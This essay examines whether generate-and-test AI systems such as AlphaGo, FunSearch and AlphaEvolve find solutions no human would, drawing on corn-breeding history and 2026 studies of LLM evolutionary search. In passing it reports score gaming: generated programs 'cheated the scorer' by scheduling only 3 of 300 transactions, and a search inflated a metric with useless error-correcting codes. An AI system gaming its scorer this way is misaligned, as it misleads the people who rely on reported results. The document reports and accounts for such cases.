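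Ordinary corn could yield this result because of *recombination*, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* cites a study that found at least 50 regions of the genome contributing to the difference in oil content between the high and low strains, none of them responsible for more than 2% of it. Dudley reports an estimate, made at generation 90, that 69 genetic factors separated the strains and that the oil-raising version of each had a frequency of about 22% in Burr's White. All of those versions were common in 1896. But a plant inherits two copies of each gene, and the chance that one plant would have had the oil-raising version in all 138 places is 0.22¹³⁸, or less than one in 10⁹⁰.

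Selection could still combine many favourable gene versions. Two high-oil ears usually get their oil from partly different genes. When their descendants cross, some plants inherit the favourable versions from both sides and have more oil than either parent line. Breeders select those plants, and the next generation varies around a higher average. There is some direct evidence of this. Researchers crossed high-oil and low-oil corn from generation 70 and let the progeny mate at random for several generations, and the genetic variation in oil content fell. Dudley takes this as a sign that selection had gathered favourable versions onto the same stretches of chromosome, and that random mating then separated them.

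The experiment answers part of Morgan's challenge, because the survivors' offspring did vary further in the direction of selection. The spread among ears in the high strains also grew as the averages rose. A report on the first 28 generations came out in 1929, six years before Morgan called the idea wrong. When breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, oil content in the high strain fell, so its variation had not run out. Dudley found no significant loss of genetic variation in the high strains between generations 69 and 98. The low-oil strain did reach the plateau that Morgan predicted, but that was because oil content cannot fall below zero.

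Morgan and de Vries were right that a closed population with finitely many genes must eventually run out of useful combinations, but they underestimated how long that takes when many genes are involved. The usual mathematical model assumes infinitely many genes of infinitely small effect, so selection hardly changes the frequency of any single gene. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls this model practical but biologically unrealistic. New mutations may also have contributed in Illinois, though nobody knows how much. Dudley thinks interactions between genes may have contributed too, because progress was much greater than breeders could have predicted from the original variation.

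The large gains did not depend on the choice of Burr's White. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that Chinese breeders who started from a mixture of 12 inbred lines raised oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles, a larger gain than the Illinois strain had made in 50.

Still, the breeders scored corn only on its oil content, and got an extreme amount of oil. The gain came with a loss of starch, which fell from 43.5% to 33.6% of the kernel between generations 65 and 100. No new organ or kind of plant appeared. As evidence about generators and scorers, the experiment shows that common parts can combine into something far outside the original range when many small parts add up. It is much weaker evidence about designs that need a part missing from the starting population.

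### What the comparison requires

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect survival and reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Arthur recasts these conditions to cover a single changing thing as well as a population. The thing's features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be so fast that it destroys what has accumulated. For a generator and a scorer, these conditions amount to inheritance, partial credit and fresh variation around the highest-scoring outputs.

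Selection can produce gains even when inheritance is weak. In the Illinois oil strains, offspring inherited about 50% of their chosen parents' advantage in the first nine generations and only 8% in generations 59 to 88, and the high-oil strain still gained about 0.16 percentage points a year. But gains do not accumulate if inheritance is too weak. Suppose that in Neander's lottery a ball that already matches sometimes gets redrawn by mistake. Arthur's formula puts the critical rate at about one redraw in 174 for seven holes and about one in 2,900 for 100 holes, so a longer design needs more faithful copying. Breeders have to accept this risk because the parents die, but a program that keeps its best candidate on file can always return to it.

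Partial credit is harder to guarantee, as Arthur shows with Lewis Carroll's word ladders. Changing HEAD into TAIL takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed in between. If every step must be a real word, it takes five (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), because one letter changes twice. For other pairs of words, no ladder exists. Similarly, if a packing rule needs two changes and each one alone makes the box count worse, no path of improving steps leads to it, and the factor nᴿ does not help. Corn oil was an easy case because nearly every favourable gene added a little oil by itself.

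Each new generation also has to vary around the previous winners, with some offspring exceeding them. The Illinois breeders got this variation from recombination. If they had grown genetically identical copies of the best ear each year, the high-oil strain would have stopped at roughly the oil content of the best plant of 1896, apart from new mutations.

### Biased mutation

A modern form of the mutationists' argument doesn't depend on variation running out. Mutation produces some changes more often than others, and the biologists Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus argued in 2001 that this bias can steer adaptation even when every available change is beneficial.

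Suppose one helpful mutation arises five times as often as another, but the other is twice as useful. When mutations are rare, whichever becomes established first usually spreads through the population. The rate at which a mutation becomes established is roughly proportional to how often it arises multiplied by how useful it is, so the odds are about 5 to 2 in favour of the more common one. When both are already plentiful in the population, the difference in how often they arise matters much less, and the more useful mutation tends to prevail. This restates Beatty's point about what starts the change in terms of how often each mutation arises.

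In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (2017), Stoltzfus and David McCandlish tested whether mutation bias influences which beneficial changes evolve. Each DNA base can change into three others. One of those changes is a *transition*, which in most organisms mutation produces more often than the other two, the *transversions*. If mutation had no influence, about a third of the beneficial changes that evolve should be transitions. Stoltzfus and McCandlish collected adaptive protein changes that had evolved independently more than once, in nature or in the laboratory, and found that far more than a third were transitions. The bias affects which of several beneficial changes a population evolves, but the finding doesn't show that populations fail to adapt.

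Best-of-n selection behaves the same way. Suppose one kind of rule turns up once in 1,000 samples, a better, stranger kind turns up once in 5,000, and both beat everything else. With 1,000 samples, the familiar kind wins 52% of the time and the strange one 18%. With 20,000 samples, the strange kind wins 98% of the time. Over many rounds with small batches, the bias toward familiar options compounds. If the stranger option wins one time in four at each of ten steps, a search takes it at all ten about once in a million runs. Such a search can still reach an unprecedented result, as the corn did, but mostly by familiar steps.

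## Which solutions unlike any human one have such systems found?

The AI results that people most often call alien are a Go move, some records in mathematics and, since October 2026, the proof of a famous conjecture. Some are strange in the way the argument predicts, but others look more like ordinary methods that people hadn't had the patience to try before.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and early in a game nearly every empty point is a legal move.

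DeepMind had described the program in *Nature* two months earlier. Its generator was a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability. The network learned by imitation from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and it picked the move the human had played 57% of the time. The main part of the scorer was a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

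A tree search connected the two. Before each move, AlphaGo simulated many thousands of lines of play. At every position in a line, it took the move with the highest score, which was the average result of earlier lines through that move plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

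In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although players at that stage normally prefer the third or fourth. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

AlphaGo's search takes its full list of candidate moves from the rules of Go, and the policy network only affects how soon the search looks at each one. If AlphaGo had instead drawn 325 samples from the policy network, one for each empty point, they would have included this move only about 3% of the time. Under the bonus formula, if two moves look equally good so far, one with a probability of one in ten needs 999 visits before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000. A search of many thousands of lines gets that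 far, and from then on the rare move's own results determine how often the search returns to it. The reweighting objection rests on the assumption that selection can return only what the generator produced, and in Go that assumption places almost no limit on the system.

Move 37 is good evidence that a high-scoring solution can be one people would hardly ever choose. AlphaGo's estimate of how rarely a human would play it is rough, because a network that learned from human games has seen few examples of moves humans almost never make. It is harder to establish whether the move beats every human alternative, since nobody can replay the game with a different 37th move. Professionals could explain its purpose afterwards, and early moves of this type have since become common in human play.

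DeepMind also tested a copy of the policy network that had trained further through self-play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, yet the full program played better when the original, imitation-trained network supplied the probabilities. The researchers' explanation was that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to favour the single best one. The value network, however, was more useful when it learned from the stronger copy's games. So AlphaGo worked best with typical human proposals and a scorer that had not learned its judgements from people.

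### Evolving programs instead of answers

Mathematics has no complete list of candidate solutions like the legal moves in Go, so a system has to generate them. FunSearch, which evolved the packing rules c12 and c14, and its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, use a language model for this. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describe the loop as follows.

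1. A person writes a scorer, a simple starting program and some instructions. The starting program goes into a database.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from the database and builds a prompt from them.
3. The language model proposes a changed program.
4. The scorer runs the new program and gives it a number.
5. Programs that score well go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

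The database is designed to keep some variety, so that one early success does not dominate every prompt. It may hold several separate populations or keep the best program of each length.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ mainly in scale. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines, works with small language models and needs millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves files of hundreds of lines, benefits from stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

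AlphaEvolve also has what Georgiev and colleagues call a search mode, in which the evolving program searches for the answer instead of constructing it. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of objects in that time. The language model never writes the winning object and may have given it negligible probability. An ordinary search program can return an extraordinary object if the search space contains one, so the object's rarity among the model's own samples is weak evidence about whether this system will find it.

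### Cap sets and 4×4 matrices

A cap set is a collection of points in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and no three of the points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496.

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points. People had written a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, and the scorer counted the points in the resulting set. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. In high dimensions, the size of the largest cap set grows like cⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. Related FunSearch programs raised the best lower limit on c from 2.2180 to 2.2202, while the best upper limit at the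 time was about 2.756. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe this work as solving the cap set problem, which greatly overstates the result. In 2025 X-evolve, another system that evolves programs with a language model, raised the lower limit to 2.2203.

The 512-point set was new and larger than every human construction in its dimension. Its form is less alien than c14's code, because DeepMind's researchers could find regularities in the winning program and restate the set as a short explicit construction of the sort a combinatorialist might have written.

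AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The school method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4×4 case. Chen and Jiang report that the AlphaEvolve team tried 54 matrix sizes, and that the system matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, which leaves two where it fell short.

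Here too, the answer came from a program rather than directly from the language model. DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that gradually adjusts numerical coefficients until they form a valid multiplication method. AlphaEvolve rewrote that program, and the new version found the 48 products. The result is new, and no one has explained why these products work in terms that make them look natural. But people were also puzzled by where Strassen's seven products came from, so in this field the fact that a solution is hard to explain is poor evidence that it has a nonhuman origin.

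Whether AlphaEvolve's method beats every human one depends on whether a method may assume that ab = ba. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that makes this assumption and uses 46 multiplications. The assumption holds for numbers but not for blocks of a larger matrix, so nobody can apply his method repeatedly to large matrices as they can Strassen's or AlphaEvolve's. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed its method into one with 48 multiplications that needs only rational numbers.

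Theorists had faster methods for very large matrices long before the 4×4 record. Applied repeatedly, the 48-product method takes roughly n^2.79 steps for n×n matrices, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method and about n^2.37 for the theorists' best. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) lists an October 2026 result from OpenAI that lowers the figure to n^2.25 through a completely different approach.

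### Sixty-seven problems

Famous successes are a biased sample. The study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner is more informative because it also reports failures. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight.

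AlphaEvolve's improvements were slight. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists the values before and after AlphaEvolve for several of its earlier problems. One bound moved from 0.380927 to 0.380924. One of the largest gains was about 1.4%, in a problem about placing 11 points so that no three form a very small triangle. The paper also found that much simpler searches do about as well.

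A problem with a longer history is to find a non-negative function on a short interval, with a fixed total area, whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak. (The convolution adds up the products of the function's values at every pair of positions that sum to a given total.) Numerical searches with step functions disproved a conjecture that the best value was π/2, about 1.571, and by 2010 human researchers had reached 1.50992. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 1.5032, also with step functions. Running a cheap language model many times, for a few dollars in total, was enough to beat the human record.

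*ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports beating the human record with a small open model, reaching 1.5068. The convolution of the function it found looked very similar to that of AlphaEvolve's function. Since two quite different generators produced nearly the same shape, the shape probably comes from the problem rather than from a peculiarity of either model. This evidence is imperfect because both searches began from the same program and prompt.

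Georgiev and colleagues think the system excels at results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to assemble. They say it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need new, deep insights. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that a specialist might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team took a day or two per problem in fields where they were not specialists.

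One of their problems asks for small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. Apart from trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set was identical to a published construction outside a three-dimensional slice, and fairly similar to it inside the slice. Nobody had given the system the paper describing that construction, though the language model could have learned its ideas in training.

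The results can also depend heavily on the prompt. For a related problem, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points in certain grids of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. When the researchers told it that q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that figure. So the generator could produce the better constructions, but the search did not find them until a human supplied the target. In general, Georgiev and colleagues found that the system did much better when a specialist wrote the prompts.

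The most surprising find came after five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve, in October 2025, for pairs of card shufflings with a large d-invariant, which measures the complexity of the network of shufflings between the two. An overnight run produced a program of about 50 lines. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of cards is a power of two. When the group worked out what those lines did, they found that the networks contained enormous higher-dimensional cubes. They hadn't asked for cubes, and according to Geordie Williamson the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. Nicolás Libedinsky told Quanta Magazine that a human who had done this would be "an extremely creative human". But the search only found high-scoring pairs, and it was people who recognized the cubes in them. The result is new but not alien, since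 it became shorter and more beautiful as they studied it.

### Zarankiewicz numbers

Small research groups can now run the same kind of loop. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, a public imitation of AlphaEvolve, on an old puzzle. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of 1s that can be placed in a grid of m rows and n columns without any three rows and three columns having a 1 in all nine cells where they cross.

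The proposals came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, in later stages, Claude Opus 4.6. Each grid size cost $15 to $30 and received at least three phases of 100 proposals, with more phases if the last one had made progress. Every program had to output two grids. The first scored points for its 1s, doubled if it tied the best grid so far and quadrupled if it beat it, but scored nothing if it broke the rule. The second could still earn a little if it broke the rule, with more credit for fewer violations. A plain count of 1s in legal grids would give no credit to a promising grid that is not yet legal.

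Bhan and colleagues tried 51 grid sizes, 44 of which had no known answer. For three of these, the system found a grid that reached the already proven upper limit, which settles the exact value. With 11 rows and 21 columns, for example, the answer is 116 ones in 231 cells. For the other 41, it gave the first explicit lower limits. The remaining seven sizes had known answers and served as a check. The system matched four and fell short on three, so some of the 41 new limits can probably be improved too, although they think many may already be optimal.

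These grids are new, but they improve on human work only in that no one had published any for these sizes. Any programmer who had worked on puzzles like this would recognise the methods used to find them. Bhan and colleagues published the seven programs that reached a known or newly settled optimum. Two do little more than print a grid already written into the code. Two build on patterns in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, a standard technique in the field. The other three start from a decent grid, remove some 1s at random, refill it greedily and repeat.

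### The Unique Games proof

One of the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, is a stronger candidate for a strange solution. It is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose someone has to colour the regions of a map, and each rule links two regions so that any colour for the first allows exactly one colour for the second. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one region, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if that fails. The conjecture is that when no colouring obeys every rule and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish maps where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from maps where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. If the conjecture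 is true, then for many practical problems it is also NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Aaronson, her husband, published the messages she sent on the evening of the release. Proofs in this area usually rely on a *code*, which represents each possible choice as a long string so that a test can catch inconsistencies by reading only a few positions. Known codes include the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof uses neither and instead "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She added that there may still be a proof based on the half-space code, which she considers natural.

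If she is right about that, this is what we would expect from the argument when the scorer doesn't depend on human habits. A proof checker tests only validity, so a bizarre valid proof does as well as an elegant one. The proof is new and succeeds where people had not, though specialists were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread in September.

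The claim that people would not have built it this way rests on one expert's first impression. Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written, with irrelevant citations and claims throughout, that she needed an AI model's help to read it, so some of the strangeness could come from the writing. Similarly, Herrmann and Pallez could not follow c14 from its source code, and it turned out to implement a simple plan. But a new code is part of the mathematics, not the presentation, and Moshkovitz knows the existing codes well.

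Other results in the release are less unusual. One of the most important is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tentatively rates its originality as low, and the proof's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An earlier OpenAI result, a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at equal distances, drew on ideas from a distant field (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In both cases the model mostly connected existing ideas.

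### How OpenAI produced it

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model and says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful consumer service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

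The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and roughly one in 11 led to a published result. This is selection among problems, not among many answers to one problem, and it favours whatever the model happened to be good at. OpenAI published the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta function proof did not come from the standard procedure, so the averages may not describe the hardest results. The Unique Games proof could be another exception. The finished Unique Games proof was confirmed in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe any outside scorer that guided the search.

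That makes the proof weak evidence about generate-and-test with an imitation-trained generator, because the model probably did not learn by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at many problems, is a form of retraining on the winners. After such training, what is typical for the generator is no longer the same as what is typical for people. The finished proof would look the same whether the model now often produces codes this bizarre or does so only under severe selection.

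OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model behind the October results, but its earlier work suggests heavy use of this method. The Decoder reports that the reinforcement learning system behind OpenAI's 2025 mathematics olympiad model also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. OpenAI very likely trained the October model in a similar way.

The models in the AlphaEvolve and Zarankiewicz work had also been trained with some reinforcement learning, though people scored their proposals with simple, open programs and limited the number of proposals to a few hundred or a few thousand. FunSearch is a cleaner case because its small language model had learned almost entirely by predicting text and code. AlphaGo's policy network is the cleanest because it had been trained only on human games when it assigned move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000.

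## Where does the novelty come from: the generator, the feedback or the scorer?

A new record from a system like AlphaEvolve doesn't show which part produced it. The language model may have supplied the unusual idea, the loop may have developed it by putting good programs back into the prompt, or the scorer may have rewarded something nobody had looked for before. In 2026 several groups tested such systems by removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring what changed.

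### The generator without a scorer

Rounds of selection can build on each other only if the generator keeps varying the winners it receives. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the scorer to see how much a language model varies programs on its own. They gave a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a short program that steers an agent around a grid. They asked the model to change the program, then to change the new version, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program, good or bad. The programs were written in a tiny language with a few loops, conditions, sensors and moves.

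To tell new structures from new details, they reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the loops, the conditions and their nesting but drops the particular moves and directions. Swapping a left turn for a right turn, for example, leaves the skeleton unchanged.

The experiment covered 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the steps returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. One typical chain soon settled into alternating between the same two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting programs, so the small size of the language does not explain why the model visited so few.

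The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the request. In 30 repeat runs, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. Most of the 50 wordings gave results closer to the first, and wordings that seemed to mean the same thing often gave very different results.

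The choice of model mattered as much. Of the seven models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225 skeletons and never repeated a program in its best chain. Models explored more with reasoning turned on than without it. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once, from one starting program, so the ranking of models is uncertain. But the spread is wide enough to show that a different prompt or model can weaken or remove the default pull towards familiar forms.

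The nᴿ bound on repeated selection is an upper limit. A generator that keeps returning to the same few structures would stay far below it, because a scorer ranking a typical 300-step chain would have only about ten structures to choose from. Selection would also change which programs the model starts from, which might lead it to new structures, but Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open. They also didn't run the programs, so they can't say how many of the 143 skeletons from random mutation were any good.

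### A language model against random mutation

One test of the two operators on a real problem comes from quantum computing, whose basic units, qubits, are prone to errors. A quantum error-correcting code spreads k protected qubits over n physical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information without being detected. A code with distance 2 can detect one error but can't correct any. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for codes that are each defined by a pair of polynomials in x and y. They used language models to evolve Python programs that list promising pairs for grids of several sizes.

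Cruz-Benito and colleagues then compared this search with simpler ones. They scored each search by adding up the largest k it found for each of eight grid sizes. They left out distance because their quick estimates of it were up to 12 times too high, while k is easy to compute exactly.

| Search | Evaluations | Sum of largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Random polynomials | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm changing polynomials | 80,000 | 703 |
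| Genetic algorithm changing programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model changing programs | 213,000 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm on programs changed numbers and loop limits and copied, deleted and recombined blocks of code. It beat the language model by 47% with about a fifteenth of the evaluations. But every code it settled on had a distance of 2 or less, so none could correct an error. The algorithm had no information about distance, and it made k large in the easiest way.

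The language model's runs were scored partly on a flawed estimate of distance, and they also produced useful codes, including one that protects 16 qubits with 288 at distance 12. The 704 doesn't reflect their usefulness. It probably comes mostly from codes as useless as the genetic algorithm's, since it includes one with a k of 160, while no code in the study's final catalogue has a k above 60. So the comparison doesn't show which operator is better at finding good codes. A genetic algorithm with feedback on distance might have found useful codes too.

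In the first run, the score rose by 40% when Gemini 3 Flash rewrote a program to try pairs with only x in one polynomial and only y in the other, the form of the best-scoring code at that point. Cruz-Benito and colleagues point out that the genetic algorithm could not have written this strategy, since it only alters and rearranges existing code.

So the language model can make a large, meaningful change in one step. But specialists already knew the family that codes of this form belong to, and none of these codes had a distance above 4. The prompt did not mention the family, though the model's training text very likely did. At two grid sizes the language model found nothing, while the genetic algorithm on polynomials found working codes with distances of 4 to 6. This may be because an early screening step tested programs only on grids with a side divisible by three.

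### Whether novelty predicts success

If language models' proposals vary too little, the models with the most varied proposals should do best in an evolutionary loop. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on eight tasks, including planning a route through 60 cities and writing rules for packing items as they arrive. Every model ran twice on each task, in the same loop of 30 generations with 10 proposals each. A candidate's novelty was measured as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

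Novelty did not predict the final score, whether averaged over the whole run or only the first generation. A model's ability to solve the task in one attempt did predict it, but models with nearly the same one-shot ability often ended with very different scores. The difference came from how often a proposal scored higher than the programs it came from. One-shot ability and the size of each change together explained 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding this rate of improvement raised the figure to 37%.

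That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a run that improves often will almost by definition end with a high score. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Zhang and colleagues paired a model that improved programs reliably with one that had similar one-shot ability but improved them less often, and let the second write a growing share of the proposals. On the 60-city route and on packing, the final score fell steadily as that share rose. The effect was weaker on a task of improving prompts. Swapping models changes more than one trait, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to refinement.

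Novelty helped only when the candidates in a generation were already close together. This is a little like the Illinois corn, where the useful variation was around the best ears. However, the novelty measure compares candidates only with others in the same run, so a run could score low and still end with a program that no person would write. The study suggests that successful runs progress in many small steps.

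### Feedback against more samples

Feedback uses more tokens, because a prompt that contains earlier programs is longer than one that only describes the task, and it grows as the run goes on. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged runs of GPT-5 mini. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Most earlier comparisons gave both sides the same number of proposals, and so gave evolution about six times the computing.

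A rerun of the comparison with equal tokens covered three evolutionary systems and five tasks: placing points to avoid small triangles (the Heilbronn problem), packing circles into a square, broadcasting data between clouds, scheduling database transactions, and scheduling requests to a language model. The rerun also excluded programs that cheated the scorer. Otherwise, evolution would have looked five times better than sampling on transaction scheduling because of a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

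Evolution then beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%. The table gives the ratio of evolution's best score to sampling's, as a range over the three systems, with the results for a second model beside it.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
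|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Broadcasting | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Request scheduling | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The results for Claude Haiku suggest that whether evolution helps depends on the task. Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn margin to a long path of improvements, where editing a good program keeps helping. But the Gemini results suggest that the model matters too, since the broadcasting task went from a tie to a margin of more than 50% when only the model changed.

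The small margins don't prove that feedback is useless, for two reasons. First, a small percentage can decide whether a result matches a record. In circle packing the goal is the largest possible sum of radii, and AlphaEvolve's record for 26 circles is about 2.636. Evolution with GPT-5 mini came very close to that, so a margin of 4% would put independent sampling near 2.53, short of the record. Second, sampling had nearly stopped improving, reaching the kind of plateau that Beirami and colleagues describe for best-of-n. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing in circle packing and 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem, while the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended.

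### Feedback without choosing parents

An evolutionary loop shows the model earlier programs and selects the better ones to show. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* separates these two steps. One of its methods prompts the model with earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without crashing, and uses the scorer to pick the best program at the end.

On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, this feedback without selection matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, on six, and independent sampling did so on four. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356, and random earlier programs 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's result. Feedback therefore helped on this problem, as it had in the token comparison, but careful choice of parents wasn't necessary. ShinkaEvolve was run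 only once per problem, so a little luck could change the order. On one problem, AlphaEvolve scored 593 points against at most 438 for the other methods, probably with a much larger budget and more expert help.

Other papers also find that some components, though not all, can be removed. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes dropping the database and sampling edits to the best solution so far. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a naive baseline matched the full system on packing 26 circles but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Whether the full system also used fewer tokens in total depends on how many tokens each evaluation used.

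A run of an evolutionary system is itself a sample, and people often keep the best of several. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used the same GPT-5 mini runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of proposals between more runs and longer ones. The answer changed with the task, the system and the budget. With about 800 proposals on request scheduling, one system did best with four runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. On the Heilbronn problem, a single 200-step run of a system called EvoX reached 0.0296 on average, and the best of 40 such runs reached 0.0352. That 19% gain comes from best-of-n over finished runs, with no feedback between them. If every further round multiplied the odds as nᴿ allows, a few long runs would usually do best, so where many short runs did better, later rounds had stopped adding much.

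### A case where prompting stalled

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, report a clearer advantage for feedback. A mobile network can divide its radio capacity among several services and guarantee some of them a minimum speed. When a signal fades, a controller has to decide which guarantees to suspend. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write such controllers as Python programs, and a simulator scored them.

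Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone drew 64 independent programs. Evolution drew 16, then made 12 rounds of four changes to the best programs so far, using a prompt that included the parent program's score and a summary of its behavior. Prompting gained little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving. On 200 simulations not used in the searches, the programs from prompting scored 0.158 on average and those from evolution 0.327. The runs varied a lot, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. In an easier version with one guaranteed service, none of 144 independently written programs beat the best fixed division of capacity, but an evolved one did.

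Both methods scored far below a rule the researchers wrote by hand (0.613). Evolution beat that rule only when it started from a strong program that the researchers supplied. It reached 0.677 when it started from the hand-written rule and 0.712 when it started from an earlier winner. Most of the quality of those controllers therefore came from the starting program.

The search also missed at least one easy repair. One evolved controller assumed that a unit of capacity could carry 12 megabits per second, when the simulator allowed at most 2.39. When the researchers read the code and corrected one number, the controller's score on its worst simulation rose from 0.32 to 0.73. The loop had shown the model the controller's overall performance, which gave little hint of which line was wrong.

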